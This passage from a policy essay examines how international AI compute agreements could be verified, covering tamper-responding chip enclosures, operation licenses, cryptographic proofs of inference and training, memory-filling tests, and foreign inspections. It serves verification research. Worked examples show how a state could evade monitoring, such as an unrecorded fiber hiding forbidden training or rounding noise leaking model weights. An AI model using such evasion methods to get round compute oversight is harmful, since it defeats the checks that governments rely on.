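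The alternatives use a coolant to carry the heat across the boundary. Air could flow through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, and radio sensors could check whether the foam has changed shape. In a liquid-cooled server, a closed loop of liquid could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside. Petrie and Aarne offer these as options to explore but do not report that anyone has tested them on an AI server.

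Repairs may be harder than cooling, because if an enclosure must never be opened, a fault that would otherwise need only a minor repair means losing everything inside. A bank can replace a failed module with a spare, but AI chips are expensive and break often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems.

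Larger enclosures make this worse. If each chip had a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, an enclosure with four chips would have about a 19 percent chance of containing at least one failure. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, much as storage drives include spare memory. The owner would then leave broken chips in place, but would have to buy more chips than it uses.

Sensors also raise false alarms, and they have more opportunities to do so in an AI chip, which heats up and cools down all day, than in a bank's module. In a cluster of thousands of chips, even a low rate of false alarms per chip could interrupt training regularly. If the response is permanent destruction, each false alarm also destroys a chip. Designers could make the sensors less sensitive, but that would also make attacks harder to detect.

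### Licenses and signs of life

An enclosure does not have to resist tampering forever if the chip must regularly prove that it is intact and renew its permission to operate. These requirements use separate mechanisms. To show that nobody has opened the enclosure so far, the chip sends the verifier a signed message, which Petrie and Aarne call an "all OK" signal. The verifier sends the chip a license to work for a limited time or a limited number of operations.

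A chip's owner controls which messages reach it and could block a remote order to stop. Licenses avoid this problem because the chip stops or slows down when its license runs out, unless it receives a new one. Each license carries the issuer's signature, the chip's identity number and a serial number higher than the last one used, so the owner cannot counterfeit it, share it between chips or use it twice. Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors, though for commercial reasons.

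Petrie and colleagues mention three months as a possible interval for mandatory updates, which would be far too long to prevent a state from breaking out of a treaty. The 10,000-chip data center in Gloria Z's example could reach MIRI's strict threshold in about 28 hours if the owner used all of its chips. To stop a state that has just expelled the inspectors, licenses would have to last hours or days. Frequent renewal burdens the owner, particularly if the data center has no internet connection, but licenses could enter through a one-way link that lets no data out. If a license counts operations instead of time, the owner could also leave chips idle and save up the allowance.

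Licenses also depend on the enclosure, because an owner who gets inside and removes the mechanism that enforces the license can run the chip without one. The "all OK" signal is meant to reveal such an attack in progress. If signals are due every minute and opening an enclosure without triggering the tamper response takes a day, the chip will probably send no signals during that day. The owner then has to explain the gap or find an attack that leaves the signal running.

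An owner could plausibly blame a gap on a breakdown. At the rate of interruptions Meta experienced, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 54 a day, and an owner who removed one chip a day to tamper with it would add less than 2 percent to that number. However, this would yield only 365 chips a year, and Baker and colleagues' definition of large-scale work starts at thousands. Many interruptions also end with a restart rather than a dead chip, so only some of them would help disguise a removal. The verifier could make removals harder to hide by permanently rejecting the key of any chip that had been silent for too long and demanding to see the chip itself. This would require inspection visits, but far fewer people than a permanent guard.

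### How good the enclosure has to be

Whether these mechanisms would work against a state depends on the quality of their tamper protection, which researchers who favor such mechanisms regard as an unsolved problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on discussions at an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It lists robust anti-tamper techniques among the open challenges, with state-level actors among the possible attackers.

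Much of the existing research on tamper protection deals with smart cards and other low-power devices, and designers have hardly tested its methods on AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the microscopes and ion beams attackers use are getting cheaper. Restricting this equipment would be difficult because chipmakers need the same kind to find faults in their own products. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also lists tamper protection for AI chips as an unsolved problem and notes that there is limited evidence that it works in practice.

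FlexHEG's own proponents have become less confident that enclosures can withstand states. In August 2024, they wrote that it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states likely could, and that the remaining uncertainty was how much each additional device would cost an attacker.

The effort needed to open each enclosure matters because some violations require opening many more than others. An attacker may need to open only one to steal a trained model, but a state would have to open thousands, perhaps millions, to escape a limit on training. If opening each one takes a skilled team several days and often destroys the chip, the enclosures could still prevent large-scale cheating even though every one of them is breakable. They could not if the first success leads to a quick and easy method for opening the rest. No public evidence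 settles which is more likely.

Designers can try to keep attacks difficult. O'Gara and colleagues suggest letting several kinds of sensor check and trigger one another, so that an attacker cannot study them separately, and varying the design so that one attack does not work on every chip. They also think a useful life of about three years would help, because an attacker would have to start again with each improved generation. This seems less reassuring if a state needs to defeat the protections for only one year.

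The protection needed also depends on the attacker. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes three settings. In the mildest, attackers spend little and fear discovery. Covert attackers spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery, while open attackers spend a lot and don't care if they are discovered. FlexHEG enclosures look most promising against covert attackers, since the verifier can combine them with random inspections and whistleblowers. Against open attackers, the enclosures have to work without that support, and this is the setting in which they were supposed to outperform guards.

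Dalrymple originally envisioned devices that would enforce the rules so reliably that there would be no inspectors, and no authority would need to know who owned the devices or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now consider this infeasible for at least the first versions. They call occasional physical inspections "likely a practical necessity", which also means keeping a register of owners and locations. For early deployments, they expect to rely heavily on locks, seals and cameras. So even the leading advocates of self-protecting hardware currently argue only for reducing the number of guards.

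### One device for two rivals

Even an enclosure that seems unbreakable would be useless if one side had hidden a weakness in it. The states under verification might help design and manufacture the devices, and Petrie and Aarne worry that one state could, for example, make the enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser. A state might also fear a hidden switch that would let its rival disable all of that state's chips in a crisis.

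Their main answer is openness. Both sides would study the published design, then compare randomly selected finished processors with it under a microscope. Each side would keep its own list of the device keys leaving the factory, and outsiders could check that the lists matched. This would make it harder for a vendor to certify a key that exists only in a file. Several governments would have to sign any change to the rules.

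Cankaya's objection that inspectors cannot rule out malicious circuits in a finished chip still applies. Petrie and Aarne reduce the problem by putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device and accepting the majority result. No single manufacturer could then falsify a report. But if each rival makes one processor, the manufacturer of the third decides the result whenever the rivals' processors disagree. Requiring all three to agree would avoid this, but would let either rival stop the other's chips by building its own processor to disagree.

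Disclosing the design is a bigger problem for the enclosure than for the cryptography. A cryptographic method can remain secure after everyone has read it, but makers of tamper-responding hardware usually rely partly on secrecy. IBM and Private Machines publish little about how their protections work. A treaty would require them to explain those protections fully to the engineers most interested in defeating them, so the good record of banking modules may not carry over to an enclosure that two rivals can both trust.

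### The state of development in 2026

FlexHEG is still mostly a set of designs. In 2024, a team began building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit, without trying to meet the full security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use. In April 2026, Ansari classed FlexHEG as on-chip metering, which he rated as still requiring research and development, and cited an earlier assessment that found no functional prototypes.

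Petrie and Aarne estimate that a serious development program would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is tiny compared with what AI companies spend on chips. They expect that adapting existing tamper-evident methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that the resulting enclosures could be in use within one to three years. They treat enclosures that could resist an openly hostile state as a possible separate project, and suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge whether these are feasible.

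Legal pressure has so far been weak. In January 2025, the United States published the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules that would have required extensive security measures at certain foreign data centers from 2026, but in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that month, called for exported AI chips to verify their location. Location checks require a well-protected identity key but not sensors or self-destruction, so such a law would advance only one part of the FlexHEG design.

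Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to build the mechanism into all leading AI chips, and that older chips would remain useful for advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If designers had started at the beginning of 2026, protected chips would have replaced unprotected ones between late 2029 and late 2033. An agreement signed before then would have to cover many unprotected chips, either by retrofitting them with enclosures or by controlling who can reach them.

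## The case that proofs can replace most physical trust

Under a treaty, verifiers could also leave the chips unprotected and test their answers instead. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on which machine produced it, so verifiers who can test answers have less need to trust the hardware. Cankaya wants researchers to put much less effort into advanced chips that two rival states could both trust, and more into redundant checks.

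This approach looks strongest against an owner who opens the hardware. Somebody who extracts the signing key from a chip can forge that chip's attestations, but a cryptographic proof of a computation doesn't depend on such a key. Even an owner who took apart every machine in the building could not prove a false statement, unless the mathematics or the program that checks the proof had a flaw.

### Commit, sample, recompute

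The simplest way to check an answer is to recompute it, but the verifier needs a record that the prover cannot revise afterwards. To make this record, Cankaya and colleagues place a network tap just inside the data center, where traffic is no longer encrypted for the internet but has not yet spread out to the servers. The device first removes places where a message could hide, by overwriting fields such as padding and sequence numbers and by sending packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no signal. Some of these fields must stay unpredictable to keep the network secure, but whoever chose their values could use them to send messages. The prover and the verifier therefore each commit to a random number before revealing it, and the device combines the two to generate the values.

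The device also hashes the packets in groups of an agreed size. Suppose each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word) and each hash covers 150 packets. If a 120-token answer is followed by a 70-token answer, one hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The next hash starts at token 31 of the second answer. The prover keeps an index of which hash covers which prompts and answers. The verifier does not have to trust this index, because an audit would expose a wrong entry.

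The prover must also store the traffic itself. For a data center with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would take about 1,260 petabytes a year under deliberately wasteful assumptions. The disks would cost around €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center.

The verifier chooses which hashes to audit only after receiving them, so the prover has to keep every record ready for inspection. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software later, so a cheater would have to fool future tools as well as current ones.

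For the re-computation, Cankaya wants at least three small clusters of computers in a sealed room: one the prover trusts, one the verifier trusts and one a third party trusts. The clusters come from separate supply chains and share as little code as possible, so that a single weakness is unlikely to affect all of them. Each cluster receives the same records, checks them against the hashes, runs the model again and looks for violations, such as a model that is not on the approved list. The clusters compare their verdicts before anything leaves the room. The verifier's cluster cannot hide stolen data in its verdict, because the verdict must match the others exactly.

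If the prover cannot produce a record that matches a chosen hash, it fails the audit. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. A malicious cluster could still leak one bit each time it deliberately caused a disagreement, so the parties would have to agree on how many to tolerate.

Simple, trustworthy computers are too slow to re-run a large model. Each party therefore pairs fast AI chips that it doesn't trust with a simple processor that it does. The simple processor gives the AI chips the inputs but withholds the answer that the prover claimed, because a compromised chip could just repeat that answer. Without the answer, the chip has to do the computation to produce a match.

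Exact repetition is harder than it sounds. AI chips round their results after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and occasionally the next word. If the verifier tolerates such differences, the prover can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues put the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to

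200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

Cankaya would have the prover log everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the software versions, how the prover split the model across chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. With this log, the verifier can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly, even on different hardware. He has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, though his emulator is a proof of concept that he has not optimized for speed.

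### Proving an answer without repeating it

With zero-knowledge proofs, the parties would not need the sealed room, and no device of the verifier's would ever process the prover's secrets.

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large matrices, and a verifier can check such a product without redoing the multiplication. To test the claim that *AB* = *C*, the verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For *n* × *n* matrices, this takes about *n*² steps, while ordinary multiplication takes about *n*³. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random tests, with lookup tables for steps that are not multiplications. The prover commits to the matrices in advance and proves statements about the committed values, so the verifier doesn't need to see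 them.

Producing a proof takes far more computation than checking it. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya argues that even this is fast enough for random sampling. If *n* proofs in a day all succeed, the verifier can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a violation rate above roughly 3/*n*. In his example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. One hundred chips dedicated to proofs would produce about 11,000 a day, enough to rule out a rate above 0.028 percent. That is a tight bound as a percentage, but it still leaves room for almost 5 million violations a day.

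Proving has since become much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Per parameter and token, his system was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Producing a proof still took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, however. Each reveals a little about the model, and he estimates that about 20,000 would leak the weights. At the speed he reports, 100 GPUs would produce that many in roughly five hours. He therefore recommends the system for models whose weights are already public, so a rival state's secret model would need a different system.

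FlashProve hides the model's weights. Anthropic built this research prototype with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and released it in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one NVIDIA H100 chip for a 400-billion-parameter model, with only about 17 billion parameters active for each token. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model.

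At 110 tokens per second, one chip could prove about 9,300 such requests a day, 86 times as many as Cankaya assumed, though each request is half as long. A single chip could thus provide nearly the same statistical assurance as the hundred chips in his example. Proving every request would still be impractical, because FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model.

These systems prove the work of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and this version does not always choose the same words as the original. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that FlashProve's developers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's preferred words, and none matched at every position. A data center would therefore have to serve the whole-number version from the start or accept a looser check. The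 loss in quality from serving it may be small, since for two of the models Solberg tested, the whole-number version scored within 1.6 points of the original on MMLU, a broad exam for language models.

A treaty would also need secrecy that FlashProve doesn't provide. Its users check a proof against a question and answer they already have. Under a treaty, the verifier should have only the tap's hash, so the proof would have to conceal the question and answer while showing that they match the hash. FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens and cannot check replies that involve random word choices. Solberg's system covers random choices and up to 16,384 tokens, but nobody has yet combined all of these features in one system.

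A verifier may not need proof of the whole computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to a record of all the intermediate steps and then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. A sampled check can miss a small alteration, but a covert adversary who has to cheat repeatedly would risk being caught each time.

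### Proofs about training

Training is harder to prove because each step depends on the one before it, and a large run may have millions of steps. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. Proving one step took from 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model to 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this burden with a proof about the finished model. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses a test, and the developer proves how well the committed model did on it. The measured operations took 131 seconds to prove for a 13-billion-parameter model. Such a proof could show that a model passed a required safety evaluation, but it would not help enforce a limit on training, because it does not cover how the developer obtained the weights.

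*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that the developer's overhead could be only 2 to 10 percent if the auditor checks random samples. By the paper's account, Baker and colleagues had put the overhead of proving training at a factor of about 500,000. The developer would commit to the training data, the model's design and its initial weights, and then hash selected intermediate results at every step. When the auditor challenged a step, the developer would rerun it and prove that the results matched the hashes.

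Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about three years, compared with six to ten for custom verification chips. This is a strong argument for their scheme, since a treaty may come before protected chips are widespread. But most of the scheme is untested. They list thirteen open problems, and their overhead figure does not include proof generation. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models in which only some parameters are active at a time, like the one used for FlashProve.

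Even this scheme needs some physical monitoring. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer that supplies all the records could fabricate a consistent set for computations that never took place. They therefore want taps on the cables between servers. They accept that a network card that attests to its own software could serve at first, but consider auditor-owned taps necessary against well-resourced adversaries.

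### Soundness and completeness

Soundness means that a declared computation was as claimed, with the stated model producing the stated output from the stated input. Cryptography provides this extremely well. Under an idealized model of the hash function, Solberg puts the chance of a false statement passing his interactive proof at 2^−103, and the prover's control of the hardware does not change that figure.

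Completeness, as a treaty needs it, means that nothing else was computed. (Cryptographers use the word differently, for the property that an honest prover can always convince the verifier.) If *D* is the set of computations the prover declared and *R* is the set that actually ran, soundness requires every member of *D* to be correct, while completeness requires

*R* ⊆ *D*.

The verifier samples only from *D*, so it can never check a computation that is in *R* but not in *D*. Taking more samples would not reveal such a computation, even if the verifier demanded a proof of every declared computation.

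Supporters of digital checks have a partial answer, which is to leave no room for undeclared work. Cankaya and colleagues argue that once the verifier has confirmed enough of the declared work, it can be confident that the cluster had no time or spare capacity for anything else. The accounting would have to be accurate to within a percent or better. The verifier must also know how many chips there are and have some way to check that chips declared idle really are idle.

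Memory-filling tests, which build on the timed memory questions that Cankaya considers, could help with idle chips. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory and storage with incompressible random data, then asks what is stored at randomly chosen locations. If the owner has kept some space for another purpose, part of the random data must be missing or stored elsewhere, and a wrong or late reply would reveal this.

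The test does not need many questions. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.3 percent of the memory in a server with two terabytes. If the owner had discarded that much of the random data, 500 questions would expose the gap with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.013)^500 ≈ 99.9 percent.

Cankaya estimates that filling a whole pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its solid-state drives would take hours, during which the machines could not do useful work. The verifier would not have to trust the machines' software, but it would need a trustworthy clock near the memory and a complete list of the memory installed, because an unlisted module would remain free for other work.

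### One pod with an extra fiber

Suppose a site has ten pods of 300 chips each. The treaty allows the owner to run approved models but forbids undeclared training. Each pod has one tapped link to the outside world, but pod 7 also has an unrecorded optical fiber. Customers keep pod 7 busy two-thirds of the time. The owner declares it idle for the rest, but uses those hours to train a forbidden model, moving data in and results out through the extra fiber.

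If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, the hidden work averages

300 × 10^15 × 1/3 = 10^17 operations per second,

the same as in Gloria Z's example, so the site could cross MIRI's strict threshold in about four months.

During those months, every hash matches its stored record because none of the hidden traffic passed through the tap. Recomputing the sampled answers reproduces them exactly, with the same results on all three clusters. If the owner supplies a zero-knowledge proof for every declared job, every proof is valid because the owner did all the declared work honestly. The capacity accounts balance because the owner has declared the hidden hours as idle time.

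A memory-filling test has the best chance of exposing the owner. If the pod had to hold random data throughout a long idle period, the hidden training would have no memory to run in. But customer demand rises and falls quickly, and if the idle time comes in gaps of a few minutes, each gap will end before the memory is full.

The verifier cannot infer from the tap's record that the pod exchanged no other data, because that inference depends on a physical condition, that exactly one connection leaves the pod. An inspector who had traced the cables at installation and had a reliable record of everyone who had opened the racks since would have caught the extra fiber. Radio and other stray signals would need separate defenses.

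Without the fiber or some substitute for it, the owner could still train the model but would struggle to get it out. The results would have to leave through the tap disguised as answers to customers, and those answers have to match when the clusters recompute them. The physical check therefore has to establish much less than if the verifier also relied on the insides of the chips. At this site, somebody would still need to enter the building, but they would examine the connections of ten pods instead of protecting 3,000 chips from tampering.

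## The case that states will not admit foreign guards and inspectors

A government might refuse to let a rival's engineer trace the cables of ten pods, even though the job is small. Physical access may be the term most likely to prevent an agreement. Those who hold this view want to verify compliance without foreign guards and inspectors wherever possible, because a signed agreement with imperfect checks would restrain more computing than one with excellent checks that neither side will sign.

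Even an owner that is not cheating may object, because whatever lets an inspector confirm that a state is complying may also help the inspector's government steal from that state or attack it.

### What an inspector takes home

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this the transparency-security tradeoff. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they blame it for the scarcity of arms-control agreements, and Harack and colleagues treat it as the central political problem for some AI agreements. Access is not really a single quantity, but the problem is easier to see if we pretend that it is. Let *V* be the least access with which the verifier would trust the agreement, and *P* the most access that the prover would tolerate. An agreement is then possible only if

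*V* ≤ *P*.

Better satellites lower *V*, because the verifier can learn more without asking. Inspection methods that expose fewer irrelevant secrets raise *P*.

Harack and colleagues point out that if a rival's spies have already seen everything an inspector might accidentally learn, admitting the inspector reveals nothing new. But a government rarely knows what its rival's spies have found, so it will probably act as if its secrets were still safe.

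Some governments have accepted severe punishment rather than this kind of exposure. Saddam Hussein repeatedly obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s, partly because he feared they would learn how his regime protected itself and foreign powers would use that information to attack it. His obstruction led to a bombing campaign in 1998. The tradeoff between verification and secrecy is also one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol. Offensive and defensive biology look so similar that inspectors would have had to collect information about the civilian biotechnology industry, including its trade secrets.

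A data center holds secrets about both its models and their use. A spy who copies a model's weights has the model, but would still need a factory to build a missile from a stolen design. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, so a record of what their chips did could reveal what they were planning or whom they were watching.

Even the location of the chips is sensitive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the model treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, would require each state to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. The state would have to report the location, type and number of the chips and how they are connected, and update this information at least every 90 days. Another article would allow states to respond to a violation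 by sabotaging, seizing or bombing AI hardware. The treaty document presents it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to monitor and disable. For the owner, registering them means giving a rival an up-to-date list of targets and a legal argument for attacking them. Even a state that intends to comply would have to worry about a false accusation.

Harack and colleagues suggest that putting data centers in containers might solve the location problem. Inspectors would check a container and fit it with monitoring equipment, and the owner could then move it to an undisclosed location. They list this idea as a subject for research, so it can't be relied on yet.

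### Watching from outside

States already use satellites and similar tools to watch one another's territory without asking permission. Arms-control treaties call these tools national technical means and usually forbid the parties to interfere with them. How much the tools reveal about AI depends on the size of the site. MIRI's drafters think data centers with 100,000 H100-class chips are easy to find, and that sites with 10,000 are probably also fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

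These tools are therefore best at finding large undeclared sites. At a declared site, heat and electricity use indicate roughly how heavily the chips are used but not what they are computing.

Electricity meters can be more informative if they are close to the chips. In the earlier example, the owner declared a pod of 300 chips idle for a third of the time while secretly using it for training. If each chip draws up to 700 watts, the pod draws up to 210 kilowatts, and a meter on its power supply would show that it was not idle. A meter where the power line enters the site would register the same 210 kilowatts, but that is only a tenth of the maximum draw of all 3,000 chips and might be mistaken for normal use on a busy evening. The more useful meter is therefore inside the building, where the owner could tamper with it.

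A camera could let inspectors look inside a facility without traveling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes live video inspections, in which American export-control officials or accredited auditors would watch over a secure connection to confirm that exported chips are where their buyers claim. This would be cheaper than a visit and would let the owner keep the camera away from unrelated secrets, but the owner could also keep it away from an extra cable. The paper warns that software could replace the live picture with a generated one of a compliant facility, and it suggests video mainly as a follow-up to an earlier visit in person.

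Another way to limit foreign presence is to send inspectors only when there is a specific suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member the right to request this kind of inspection, called a challenge inspection, anywhere on another member's territory. MIRI's draft treaty adapts the idea with a limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country. Both the requesting state and the inspected state would have to approve the inspectors, and the inspected state would have to let them in within 24 hours. During those hours, other states could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

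Challenge inspections should work reasonably well against secret data centers, because searching vehicles would make it hard to remove thousands of chips in a day. They would work less well against secret use of a declared data center, because the owner could delete a forbidden model and pull out unrecorded fiber long before the inspectors arrived.

The draft's voting rule is a bigger weakness. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, which is where the other would most want one. A veto would look suspicious, but whoever requested the inspection was presumably suspicious already.

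### Sending out nothing but a verdict

If states mainly fear what inspectors learn, the parties could design inspections that cover a great deal of information but release almost none of it. In the sealed room for re-computation, for example, computers process the prover's secrets and send out only an agreed result.

Harack and colleagues consider adding human assessors. Software can check only what its designers anticipated, and a person might recognize that something is wrong when automated tests are inconclusive. The assessors would examine selected data inside a closed facility, then send the two governments one bit per judgment, compliant or not. Harack and colleagues leave open how to send the bit, but mention as one possibility a flag that both sides can see from far outside the building.

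One bit at a time is too slow a channel for stealing a model. A model of one terabyte contains 8 × 10^12 bits. At 1,000 judgments a day, smuggling it out through the verdicts would take

8 × 10^12 ÷ 1,000 = 8 × 10^9 days,

or about 22 million years. Smaller secrets are a different matter, because a single dishonest verdict could be a prearranged signal about one military fact.

Assessors' memories are harder to control than their verdicts, because the parties cannot erase what a person has learned as they can wipe a computer. For moderately sensitive material, Harack and colleagues suggest banning assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live and work for years in places cut off from outside networks. The researchers consider this unworkable in most situations and would reserve it for a dispute that nothing else could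 settle.

A milder precedent exists in commerce, where Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But these companies want to sell to the governments that examine them, so their relationship is friendlier than one between military rivals.

These precautions protect the prover's secrets, but they do not replace the inspector who traced the wiring at the data center.

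### Neutral ground

Harack and colleagues expect the room's location to be a difficult part of the negotiations. A host state can restrict which people and equipment reach a building, monitor signals coming out of it, and ultimately seize it by force. Foreign guards would not remove this advantage, just as an embassy's own guards do not stop the host country from controlling the territory around it.

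They prefer a neutral data center in a country not closely aligned with either side. Both parties would inspect and monitor the hardware, and in normal operation nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both. Each might also reserve the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building if someone attacked it.

The center would check declared jobs against the prover's earlier commitments, as the sealed room does. The verifier could keep some of its tests secret so that the prover could not prepare a model to pass them. A neutral site also helps protect that secrecy, since the prover would learn the tests if it could tamper with the machines.

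Under joint control, if either party can stop data from entering, a cheater can block the audit that would expose it, a drawback the researchers do not dwell on. The treaty would probably have to count an unexplained refusal as a failed audit.

If verification takes place on neutral ground, a rival's experts do not need to examine secret models on the prover's soil. But somebody must still check the hardware in the prover's data center, where the commitments originate.

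A more ambitious version would move the main work as well as the audits. States could train and run their large models in neutral data centers, next to the machines that check them. There would be fewer sites to monitor, and a state that broke the agreement would risk losing the chips it had placed abroad. Each side would still have to know that the other had no large data center at home, but this is what satellites are best at checking. The plan seems plausible for commercial AI, but it is hard to imagine an army keeping its wartime computers in a third country, where its enemy has a say over who enters the building.

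### What rivals have accepted before

Rival states have admitted each other's inspectors. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and agreed to thirteen years of inspections at designated plants that had made such missiles. Inspectors could continuously watch the plants' perimeters and gates, weigh any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it.

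The inspectors' rights largely ended at the gate. According to MIRI, they could not enter the trucks or the plants. The arrangement is good evidence that rivals will tolerate a foreign presence for years, but weaker evidence that they will let foreigners walk around inside.

Under START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced long-range nuclear forces, inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years. The two sides also exchanged diagrams of their sites under a confidential agreement and shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. So both sides disclosed sensitive military information, but within categories they had negotiated in advance.

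The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities from the inside, using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, or about two cameras and 33 seals per facility on average. Seals have known weaknesses, but they and the cameras let the agency watch many places without stationing someone in each. Its inspectors also measure nuclear material, take environmental samples and use satellite images. Agency staff must keep what they learn confidential and face criminal penalties for leaks.

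The International Atomic Energy Agency mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, to confirm that they use their nuclear material peacefully. Those countries accept inspection partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The precedent is therefore less helpful for the two leading AI powers, which would have to open their most valuable facilities to each other. Domestic precedents are limited in a similar way. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every American commercial nuclear power plant, but they work for the government that licenses the plant.

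Inspection itself needs no new technology. Ansari thinks states could begin periodic and surprise visits now, though these leave gaps between visits and take a lot of labor, which makes staffing the main constraint. He is less encouraging about inspections meant to expose active deception. Specialists in AI auditing have described a top level of assurance that combines short-notice visits with destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring, but they don't consider it feasible yet.

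### How a data center differs from a missile plant

The INF gate worked because the forbidden object was large and had to leave by road. Inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile. Inspectors looking for an AI model could not screen by size, because a one-terabyte model fits on a drive that a technician could carry in a pocket. A model can also leave through a cable, or be just as useful without leaving the building.

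Approved and forbidden work also use the same machines. Missile inspectors faced a similar problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the two were identical on the outside but had different warheads, and the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted. The paper argues that AI has no equivalent test for whether a system will be harmful.

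A limit on the amount of training is easier to check than a ban on harmful systems because both sides can agree on how to count operations. But no instrument at the gate can count them, so the verifier needs evidence from the chips or cables. To get it, the verifier must enter the building or rely on equipment inside.

Inspecting traffic at a gate would be much more useful for keeping an inventory of hardware than for keeping out a thin fiber or a small radio, which it would not reliably stop. Thousands of AI chips, with their racks and cooling, are bulky enough for inspectors to notice on a truck, and inspectors at the entrance would not see any model or data. This is close to what the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in 1987, but it would also require an initial count and checks on what enters as well as what leaves.

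The objection is therefore strongest against foreigners examining models or military computations. It is weaker against a rival's monitors at the entrance of a commercial data center. It is probably also weaker against occasional escorted visits to trace cables there, because a cable's route reveals little about the data it carries.

### The access that draft agreements ask for

MIRI's draft treaty would require much more than control over who enters a facility. States would have 120 days to move all their larger clusters into declared facilities that inspectors could visit. MIRI suggests that inspectors be able to reach each cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. Chip use would be verified continuously and on-site, by means that may include inspectors, cameras,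 power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms and re-running declared work.

The most intrusive rules apply to training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, which would be legal but supervised. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present at the training facility and approve the run in writing before it started, and either could refuse. The owner would have to show the treaty's technical body all the training code and data, and hand over copies of the model on request. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away.

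The draft is inconsistent about where this information could go. One article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered, but under another, states will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A company handing over its weights would want to know which article prevails.

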